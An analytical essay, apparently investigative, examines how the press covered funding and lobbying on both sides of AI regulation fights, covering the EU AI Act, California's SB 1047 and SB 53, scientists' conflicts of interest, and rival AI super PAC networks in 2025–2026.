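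The headline's phrase "Silicon Valley doomers" makes it hard to tell philanthropists who fund safety research from chief executives who sell AI, though the two may want different laws even when they give the same warning. Sunak's plans produced a summit, a government institute to test models, and voluntary agreements with the companies, but his government passed no law to bind them. If doomers shaped the plans, they got much less than many of them wanted, and the companies had little to object to.

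"Doomers" is also as loaded a word as "doomsayers", which Politico put in a headline the following February.

Hassabis still had access to government after Sunak left office. The *New Statesman* traced the Labour government's commitment to AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, where the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced him to Keir Starmer's ministers as a guest. Google had a large commercial stake in what that cabinet decided. A register of grants or lobbying fees would not show the value of such an invitation, and a reporter who looked only at philanthropic networks in Westminster would miss it.

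### The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency

Bordelon wrote about the philanthropists' European work in March 2024, in an article headlined *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. The group was the Future of Life Institute, and Bordelon linked its windfall to its advocacy in Brussels. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site about nonprofits, gives the article's web address in its profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, and the address contains the phrase "crypto war chest".

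The money came from Vitalik Buterin. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of the supply as a way to promote it, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. The tokens rose sharply in value, and in 2021 he gave a large share of them to the institute.

The $660 million was a valuation of the gift. In March 2026 Buterin put the sum the institute realised at about $500 million. The gap isn't surprising, since prices of such tokens swing violently and a large sale can push them down. Half a billion dollars is still an enormous sum for an advocacy group, and Bordelon was right to write about it. The description "little-known" is more doubtful, because a year earlier newspapers around the world had covered the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which Elon Musk signed.

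"War chest" also suggests that the whole sum would go into politics. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 on everything from grants to campaigns. Rojas, writing for AFP, converted the technology industry's annual lobbying budget in Brussels to $177 million. The gift equals nearly three years of that budget, but it is fairer to compare annual spending. The institute's spending for the year was about a quarter of the industry's Brussels budget, and only some of it went to Brussels.

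The Future of Life Institute was open about its aims in Europe. It runs a popular website about the AI Act, and the site's *About us* page names the institute as the owner and gives its number in the EU register. Its one-sentence statement of its goal in Germany's Lobbyregister, *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), says that it wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI models. When France and its allies tried to remove such models from the Act, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, campaigned to keep them in.

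General-purpose systems stayed in the Act, so by the standard that Chander applied to OpenAI, the institute got what it asked for too. In another report, which the Armenian site NEWS.am summarised, Politico credited the institute with influencing some of the most disputed parts of the Act and said that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups work for the industry, though the summary also mentioned the institute's Silicon Valley ties and its backing from Musk. As with OpenAI, however, lobbying may not explain the outcome, because after ChatGPT's release politicians had plenty of reasons of their own to want general-purpose AI in the law. Smaller groups had also asked for it, such as the German safety organisation KIRA, whose lobbying appears in Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026).

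Buterin's 2026 statement suggests that a donor's name can be a poor guide to a charity's agenda. He said that he no longer felt closely aligned with the institute, and that large political campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or provoke a global backlash. He couldn't take the money back, so the institute was by then spending his gift on a strategy he disliked. A reporter could still accurately write that Buterin's money paid for the campaign, but not that the campaign was his.

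### Effective altruists in the Commission

By 2026 reporters were asking about the officials who would enforce the Act. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a March article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had links to effective altruism. He thought their concern with catastrophe was gaining ground over an older tradition focused on human rights, and that this could affect how the EU regulates companies.

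The same journalist had earlier asked about Mistral's deal with Microsoft, so his work allows a small comparison of how he treated the two sides. Both times he asked whether a network of private ties had affected public rules, and he left the question open. "Catastrophist" is a loaded word, though MLex labelled the article as comment. Assessing his claim requires knowing what the links are, because an official who once drew a salary from an effective-altruist funder has a different kind of tie from one who went to a discussion group at university.

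Bertuzzi's article and the Observatory's report on the code also offer rival explanations for why drafts of the code required companies to assess catastrophic risks, such as nuclear dangers or loss of human oversight, but made assessing discrimination optional. The Observatory attributed this to Google and Microsoft. Bertuzzi's article would lead a reader to suspect officials who cared more about catastrophe than about rights. The Observatory has the better evidence, because it found a written request that matched the change. Still, the companies could have succeeded partly because some of the people deciding already thought catastrophe mattered more, which a reporter who investigates only one network would miss.

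The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch doubts that the companies and the "doomer" network are really opposed. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This is close to Deborah Raji's argument in Washington, and both need an example of a rule that the movement's money pushed in the companies' favour. The Future of Life Institute's fight to keep general-purpose models in the Act is evidence against AlgorithmWatch's view.

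### Did EU rules expose one side more?

On the EU register, companies report their lobbying costs and nonprofits report their donors. Since September 2021, bodies that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to report a lobbying budget. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), for example, reproduces the register entry of a group that works on AI governance and had a budget of just under €2 million in 2023. The entry lists five contributors who provided about 96% of that, including €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute. It also gives the number of lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff, but not what they cost.

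Even these disclosures don't always identify the people who provided the money. The Future Society's largest contributor was DALHAP Investments Limited, which gave €750,000. Another €377,000 came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for many donors. Germany's register has a similar gap. Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) shows that the institute received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation, but not where that foundation got the money. The same entry lists three people who lobby for the institute in Germany and reports no spending on that lobbying.

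Companies disclose their lobbying spending, and the press regularly reports the totals. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, citing research by the Observatory and LobbyControl. The figure had been €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Agence Europe, 2025). These sums cover lobbying on every digital law, from privacy to online shopping, so they are a poor measure of lobbying on AI alone.

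These figures are also easy to misuse. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a total of €73 million for technology, but counts only the 23 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. The total could be misread as showing that spending had halved within a year, although the budgets of those 23 had grown by 58% since 2020. Meta spent the most, with more than €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million. The register is also full of errors, according to the report, and at least 16 of the 189 entries with budgets of €1 million or more looked implausibly high.

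A reporter in Brussels can easily learn that Meta spends over €10 million on lobbying and that the Future of Life Institute helps pay for The Future Society. It is harder to find the institute's lobbying budget or the companies that fund a think tank. CEPS, for example, charges corporate members between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. The register requires a nonprofit to name contributors that provide at least 10% of its budget, so a think tank with a budget above €300,000 doesn't have to name a company that pays even the top fee.

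Meeting records cover both sides more equally. The Future Society had three meetings with commissioners' staff about the AI Act in October and November 2023, as negotiations were ending. Google had reported ten AI meetings at that level in roughly the first ten months of the year. Google had far more access overall, but The Future Society, with two lobbyists, did well to get three meetings in two months.

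Freedom of information law also treats both sides equally, in principle. Anyone can ask the Commission for the Future of Life Institute's letters, just as Perrigo asked for OpenAI's. The law doesn't cover individual MEPs, so it can't be used to get either side's letters to them. The famous documents therefore all come from companies partly because of what people chose to request, and partly because the companies lobbied much more.

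The Observatory's own reports suggest that it was selective about whose funding it mentioned. Its investigation of the code traced the clients of three consultancies, but quoted Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute as a critic of Big Tech without mentioning the institute's fortune, which Politico had put in a headline a year earlier. *Byte by byte* called the focus on existential risk useful to the companies, yet it relied on research by The Future Society and did not name that group's donors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint about journalists who quote a warning without saying who paid for it fits these reports well.

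## California's SB 1047: one fight, two sets of exposés

In 2024, both sides of the fight over SB 1047 argued in public about a bill whose drafts anyone could read, whereas in Brussels it took leaks and freedom of information requests to learn what companies had asked for. The press also ran a conflict-of-interest story about a well-known scientist on each side of the California fight, less than a month apart, which makes it a good case for comparing how journalists handled similar ties.

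Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train, which was more than anyone was known to have spent on training a model. It required developers to publish a safety plan, test whether a model could cause "critical harm", be able to shut it down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

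In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047 had three, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). They were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it by more than three to one in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

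### The campaign against the bill

The loudest opponent was a16z. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of the firm's partners on its website, asked Californians to phone their Assembly members and urge a no vote. An open letter followed. Wiener replied on 1 July, and a16z's chief legal officer answered with a 14-page response on 2 August. The firm also hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto, according to a Fast Company report cited by The American Prospect. Newsom had been caught breaking his own Covid rules at Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant.

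Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, organised a letter from dozens of founders. It also formally lobbied in California for the first time, hiring a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Y Combinator and a16z both said they were defending "little tech", though both had invested in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen of a16z sat on Meta's board.

Google and Meta wrote their own letters. OpenAI let others speak for it until mid-August, when it said that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). The trade groups against the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet.

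Anthropic belonged to TechNet too, but negotiated separately. It offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, got many of the changes it wanted and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, endorsed the bill days before the final votes. Reporters who wrote that "the industry" opposed SB 1047 were right about most of the industry.

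The Chamber of Commerce tried to show that voters also opposed the bill. Its pollster described a new state agency that would make "small startup companies" risk tens of millions of dollars in fines, then asked people whether they approved. Only 28% did, while 46% were opposed. Politico's California newsletter reported the result before the Chamber published the question, though it also mentioned polls that pointed the other way. The American Prospect obtained the wording, and a Democratic strategist with no role in the bill called it "really badly biased".

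The rival polls came from interested parties too. The AI Policy Institute, whose poll found 70% support, gets money from Jaan Tallinn's fund. *The American Prospect* called the institute "pro-regulation" without naming a donor. The best figure probably comes from a poll that both sides helped to word. It found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%, according to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill.

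On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill the next day. *The American Prospect* looked at the 20 largest career contributors to each of three signers, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. It counted $4.2 million from technology companies, their investors and their employees. It also reported that Lofgren's daughter worked for Google's legal team and that Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

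Readers should know about these interests, but they don't show why anyone signed. All three members represent parts of Silicon Valley, where many people work for these companies, so some of the $4.2 million came from their own constituents over several decades.

### What the bill said at each date

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, among others. Several disputed clauses changed between versions, so some claims about the bill that were fair in July were wrong by September.

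The most frightening claim was that developers could go to prison. The summer drafts required a developer to certify compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Midha said that someone could go to jail for misrepresenting a model to the agency, which was true if they did it deliberately. Y Combinator's letter was wrong to say that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse, because a mistaken forecast isn't perjury.

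In its legal letter, a16z (2024) made a more careful argument. It accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but said that executives would be swearing to guesses about what a new model might do. Lawyers, it argued, would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. That is a reasonable objection to the clause. Legislators dropped the perjury penalty in August, and the final text requires only a "statement of compliance" to the attorney general. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) still treated the jail story as a rumour spread by venture capital firms, which is fair to Y Combinator's version but not to a16z's.

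Midha also said developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this didn't mean certainty. Six weeks later, the firm's own legal letter quoted that sentence as an example of vagueness. In August legislators replaced "assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care".

The "kill switch" is harder to judge. The June draft required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, or any derivatives "controlled by a developer". The a16z letter pointed out that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. Read literally, the draft might have required a company to be able to switch off its original model wherever it was running, including on other people's machines.

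But the same draft counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so a copy that a student had downloaded was out of the developer's control and the shutdown duty did not apply to it. The Assembly committee had already said in June that open-source developers could "rest easy" about this. The final text removed any doubt by adding "controlled by a developer" to the wording on the covered model itself.

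The bill's text therefore gave little support to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, when she wrote on 6 August that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Li (2024) worried in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* that programmers would fear the deletion of programs they had downloaded. NetChoice, another technology trade group, likewise wrote in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* that the bill "mandates 'kill switches' for AI systems", without mentioning the limit to systems that a developer controls. Li would have had a stronger case if she had argued only about liability, because even without a kill switch, a company such as Meta might stop giving models away if it could be sued over what strangers did with them.

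The argument about start-ups was partly right. The $100 million threshold kept out nearly all of them, and when a16z answered that many start-ups had raised more than that, it confused a company's total funding with the cost of one training run. The letter also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the duties applied only to a "developer", meaning someone who had trained the model or retrained it with an enormous amount of computing power. The letter was right, however, that the draft set no minimum cost for such retraining. The final version set one at $10 million.

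At least four complaints in a16z's letter match changes in the final text. They concern perjury, the shutdown wording, the cost of retraining and the risk that competitors could get a company's safety documents through a public-records request. Others, above all Anthropic, had also asked for changes, so a16z doesn't deserve all the credit. But readers of the harshest coverage wouldn't have known that the firm had found real gaps in the bill.

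That coverage was very harsh. In *The Nation*, Lovely wrote that people at a16z had "brazenly lied". He made the same accusation in the title of *Lies and deception*, an article he wrote with the newsletter Transformer, which now belongs to the philanthropically funded Tarbell Center. In it, he went through the campaign's claims one by one and found that two dominated, one about the demand for proof and one about the kill switch. He was right that the first was false and the second misled people. But a false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows better, and a16z's own papers come close to showing that only for the proof claim. The firm didn't respond to his request for comment.

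Nothing Politico wrote about the philanthropists was as blunt as "brazenly lied". But these were opinionated articles in left-wing magazines and a newsletter, while Politico's appeared as news.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. It launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. By the next day he was answering accusations on X that he stood to profit from a law he had helped write.

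On Friday, Pirate Wires (2024) published the accusations in an article. It reported that the Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy and that Hendrycks had testified for the bill on 2 July. SB 1047 would force large developers to test their models and pay for audits, and Gray Swan's first two products looked well suited to helping them comply. The article said this "could be" a significant conflict of interest.

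Hendrycks had replied that the bill's audits would resemble an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer them. Pirate Wires printed this reply and answered it well, pointing out that an auditor needs test results to check and that Gray Swan could sell the tools that produce them. It also noticed that Hendrycks called himself an adviser, although the company's website listed him as a co-founder.

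On 25 July, nine days after its launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and said it would never be a compliance auditor. Alexander later valued the AI shares that Hendrycks gave away at around $20 million.

The article was mostly fair. He owned shares that a new law might have made more valuable, which is a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition whether or not it influenced him. The market would have been small at first, since only a handful of companies could train models large enough to be covered, but a small company can do well with a few very rich customers.

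Pirate Wires went too far in saying that the lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Its evidence was a podcast on which the group's policy counsel said that the group gave technical advice and Wiener's office made the final decisions. Pirate Wires also had to correct a mistake about who could appoint auditors. And since it reports on other people's side jobs, it should have told readers that its founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm with investments in AI.

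### Fei-Fei Li and a16z

Li is known as the "godmother of AI" for building ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current boom. In spring 2024 she founded a company, World Labs, to build AI that understands three-dimensional space. Reuters reported that its investors included a16z, and *Fortune* repeated this on 6 May in a newsletter by its AI reporter, *The 'godmother' of AI is getting into the startup game* (Goldman, 2024). In July the Financial Times reported that the company was worth more than $1 billion and also named a16z as an investor, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024).

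Three months after its newsletter, *Fortune* published Li's article against the bill. The author's note called her a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'" but didn't mention World Labs or a16z. World Labs hadn't yet announced its investors, so an editor might have hesitated to rely on press reports. But Li knew who they were, and an editor could have asked her.

The omission mattered because the bill's opponents used the article. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted it the next day in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which introduced her as a Stanford professor. The congressional letter cited her, and so did Pelosi, who described her as California's top AI academic. OpenAI's letter against the bill then cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other members of Congress. By then, a famous scientist and nine Democrats had backed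 an argument that a16z had been making since June.

Lovely says that Li was "parroting" a16z. Those later steps are well documented, but the step from a16z to Li isn't. She had spent months asking for more public money for academic AI, and her worry about university research fits that record. Li could also have influenced a16z. Its *Investing in World Labs* says that the firm had known her for nearly two decades and that she had advised it on AI many times.

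Lovely reported the tie in *The Nation* on 15 August, nine days after Li's article came out, in one sentence near the middle of a long piece. The same day, *Fortune* ran a reply to Li by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2024), who began by expressing "enormous respect" for her work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had corrected her on the kill switch and the $100 million threshold, but in *Dear Fei-Fei* he assumed she had written in good faith and didn't mention the investment.

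Scientists who know each other tend to write polite letters, and neither man was obliged to investigate her. But Hendrycks was also a respected researcher, and his critics didn't give him the same benefit of the doubt.

### How newsrooms handled the two ties

*Fortune* is the best outlet to compare because it wrote about both people before, during and after the fight. The July story in the table is Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*; the September story is Brice (2024), *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*; and the November story is Goldman (2024), *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

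| 2024 | Subject | What readers learned about Hendrycks | What readers learned about Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Li's start-up | Nothing | a16z is an investor |
| 15 July | The dispute over the bill | Open Philanthropy funds his Center | She is a Stanford professor |
| 6 August | Li's own article | Nothing | She is the "Godmother of AI" |
| 29 September | The veto | Nothing | Her start-up has raised $230 million |
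| 13 November | Hendrycks's new advisory job | He had a stake in Gray Swan and gave it up | She is an "AI pioneer" |

Both news stories that named Hendrycks included something about his money. None of the three news stories about the fight that named Li mentioned a16z's investment in her company. One sentence in the November story even named both Li and Marc Andreessen as critics of the bill. Goldman had reported the investment herself in May, so she didn't need to research it.

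This is one of the clearest examples of unequal disclosure in the debate, because it comes from one newsroom and partly from one reporter. It is also a small example, and nothing suggests that anyone at *Fortune* meant to protect Li. The July story went on to describe a fight between safety groups and venture capitalists, and a professor probably looked like a neutral third party. Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains about this kind of assumption, but in this case it helped the side she prefers.

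The bill's supporters also overlooked interests on their own side. Lovely's article in *The Nation* never mentioned Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety or Open Philanthropy, and described the bill's backers as "civil society groups, workers, and the broader public". *Lies and deception* cited Hendrycks as proof that an expert had helped with the bill, without mentioning Gray Swan. He had given up his Gray Swan shares by then, but he still held them when much of the bill took shape. The two conflicts of interest came to light mainly because each side had a sympathetic writer with a reason to investigate the other.

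Hendrycks owned shares in a company that might have gained customers from the bill, while Li had founded World Labs, whose investor was leading the campaign against it. World Labs might eventually have had to comply with the bill itself, although a $100 million training run would have used more than 40% of the money it had raised by September. Hendrycks removed his conflict by giving up his shares. Li couldn't easily remove an investor from her company, so disclosure was the practical remedy in her case.

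Hendrycks had the more direct financial interest and was more closely involved in the bill. But he was a known advocate, whereas members of Congress were relying on Li for independent academic advice. If the purpose of disclosure is to help people decide whose judgement to trust, her tie needed mentioning at least as much as his.

### Who paid for the bill's side

According to Alexander, the bill began partly with his former girlfriend, who was asked to explain AI risk to Wiener and worked out what to say in the car on the way. *The New York Times* traced the idea to evening discussions of AI that Wiener had attended in San Francisco. Neither account involves a grant or a lobbyist, though philanthropists paid for much of what came next.

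The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was the sponsor with the closest ties to the safety donors. It spent $2.39 million in 2024, an unknown part of it on SB 1047, including a May poll that found 77% support. Encode Justice, founded by teenagers, later received money from Tallinn's fund. Economic Security California, which Alexander jokes "isn't part of our conspiracy", wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and this was added to the bill.

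California's filings don't show what either side spent on this one bill. Actors also campaigned for the bill. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, wrote to Newsom, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures signed a letter of support. People who described the bill as a project of effective altruists left out a good part of the coalition.

### Did money cause the veto?

Martin Casado, the a16z partner most prominent in the campaign, came close to taking credit for the bill's defeat. At a conference that December, he said that venture capitalists shouldn't drive the debate about regulation, but that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation" (Fortune, 2024). He had certainly helped turn a state bill into a national argument. But he said this after his side had won, and Newsom made the decision.

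Alexander, who had good reason to blame a16z, thought it was "only one of several major players" and perhaps not the one with the most political clout. He called its campaign confrontational and dishonest, but gave more weight to people who had known Newsom for years. Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had organised other technology donors. Alexander also named Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, as opponents.

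His account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side, and he admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. Some of it is satire, including an envelope of unmarked banknotes. Still, his main point is sensible. A firm that posts constantly on X will look more powerful than a donor who makes a phone call, and reporters who covered the posts may have missed the more useful relationships.

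Newsom gave other reasons. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the most expensive models. He wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings. Alexander found this dishonest, because hardly anyone had opposed the bill for sparing small models. A more charitable reading is that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Midha had argued for that in June, but Andrew Ng and other researchers had too, so the similarity is weak evidence that a16z persuaded Newsom.

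Some facts count against the idea that money alone explains the veto. The same companies lobbied the legislature and lost by wide margins in both chambers. In the weeks before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other bills on AI. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California, and a governor could worry about driving them away without having received a donation from them. The companies have a good deal of power for that reason, but it comes from jobs and tax revenue more than from campaign money.

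To show that lobbying changed the outcome, a reporter would need a source such as an aide who had expected Newsom to sign the bill and could say what changed his mind. Documents are unlikely to help, since California's public-records law exempts the governor's correspondence. The available evidence shows that opponents paid for very good access to Newsom and that he vetoed the bill, as they had hoped. That is only suggestive, and about as strong as Politico's evidence that a Horizon fellow shaped the Senate's licensing plan.

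### The 2025 fights

Newsom asked Li to help lead a group of experts to suggest better rules. Alexander wrongly expected nothing to come of it, and compared it to O.J. Simpson's search for the real killer. The group reported in June 2025 and recommended more openness from AI developers, including reports of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

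The new law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell the state about serious incidents. It has no compulsory audits and no shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it. A sceptic could say that the companies had spent a year getting a law they would accept. But Li's group recommended binding rules while a16z was still an investor in her company. That counts in her favour, and the accounts of her *Fortune* article appeared too early to include it.

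Questions about funding returned within weeks. Zeff reported that in October David Sacks of the White House and Jason Kwon of OpenAI separately suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for hidden billionaires. OpenAI, like reporters, was now investigating who paid for AI safety work. As part of its legal dispute with Musk, it had already subpoenaed Encode, which had sponsored both of Wiener's bills, to find out whether Musk was behind its critics.

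The investors had organised as well. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by a16z and Y Combinator, campaigned that summer against two bills on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends. AB 1064 would have kept these chatbots away from children if they could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. SB 243 mostly required warnings and a procedure for users who talked about suicide. In its advertisements, the network told Californians that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms" and asked legislators to stand with "Little Tech".

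Lima-Strong (2025) took the figures in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* from state filings and Meta's political ad library. The lobbying totals cover every bill a group worked on in the first half of 2025.

| Group | Side on AB 1064 | Lobbying in California |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA, a trade association | Against | $60,000 |
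| American Innovators Network | Against | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | For | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | For | $1,500 |

The four industry groups together outspent the two advocacy groups by about five to one, not counting direct spending by Google or Meta. The American Innovators Network spent the least of the four on lobbying, but it had also spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements in three months. More than half of its recorded spending therefore did not appear in the lobbying reports.

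Lima-Strong was also more even-handed about funding than most people who had covered SB 1047. He told readers that Google, Apple and Amazon help fund the Chamber of Progress, and that the Omidyar Network funds both Tech Oversight's parent organisation and Tech Policy Press, which published the article. The article opened with a note that the Tarbell Center had paid for the reporting.

The network asked Newsom to veto both bills. In October he vetoed AB 1064, the one its advertisements had attacked, and signed SB 243.

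## Super PACs and paid influencers: the same tools on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs for national elections, launched in August 2025, while a16z's start-up coalition was fighting the companion bills in Sacramento. The network's fund was much larger than the coalition's, with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Within months, its opponents set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted stronger AI rules. Super PACs on both sides report to the same federal agency, so reporters no longer had to compare a research grant with a lobbying bill.

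### Two networks with the same structure

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its main committee passes money to two others, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

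The size of the fund is less certain than most reports suggested. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, Koltai (2026) put the donations from a16z, its founders, Brockman and his wife at $125 million. She also found that the main committee had paid out about $52 million, which should have left it with about $73 million. But Stan reported that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* had earlier described the $125 million as a claim and put disclosed donations at $50 million, so some of the money may have been promised but never paid. Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that Brockman, for instance, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

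Public First copied the two-party design. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and a third super PAC can back either. Their parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors. The parent said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and Koltai put the company's total at $40 million by November.

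Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections, a restriction many reports missed. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in Molly White's spending tracker, describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. A pre-election version of the page showed that the three super PACs had raised $12.9 million. It listed $3.15 million of that under Anthropic's name, but the money all came from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

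The condition on Anthropic's $40 million probably matters less than it seems to, because the money can pay for staff, polling and issue campaigns, which frees other donors' gifts for election advertising. A reporter can fairly call Anthropic the network's biggest known backer, but shouldn't write that the company paid for the ads.

### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By 19 February a super PAC backed by "AI billionaires" had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was responding with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

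By the June primary, the two networks had spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries, according to figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for *The Intercept*. About $8.1 million went to attacking him and $13.2 million to supporting him, though Stan puts the support at about $15 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

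Public First therefore outspent its rival by at least three to two but lost. Leading the Future got the result it wanted but gained little from it, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. One result is not enough to tell whether either side's money influenced voters. Bores told *The Intercept* that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

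Early coverage sometimes described the two networks in uneven terms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) called Public First a "political advocacy group", but called Leading the Future "billionaire-backed" and said it planned to "stack Congress" with allies. Public First also wanted allies in Congress and took money from very rich people. The headline was wrong too, because Anthropic's gift could not be used to elect candidates. Effective altruists had complained in 2023 that reporters made philanthropists sound sinister and companies sound normal, but this article used the friendlier words for the side that wanted safety rules.

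### After the primaries

White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day. More than two thirds of her headline figure of $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry. Of the AI money, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. This split doesn't show clearly what the donors wanted, because so much of the Democratic share went to the fight over Bores, where both networks spent money in the same party's primary.

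Both networks became cautious after that fight. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan, who cited *Wired*'s reporting. Public First had spent $1.1 million by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article.

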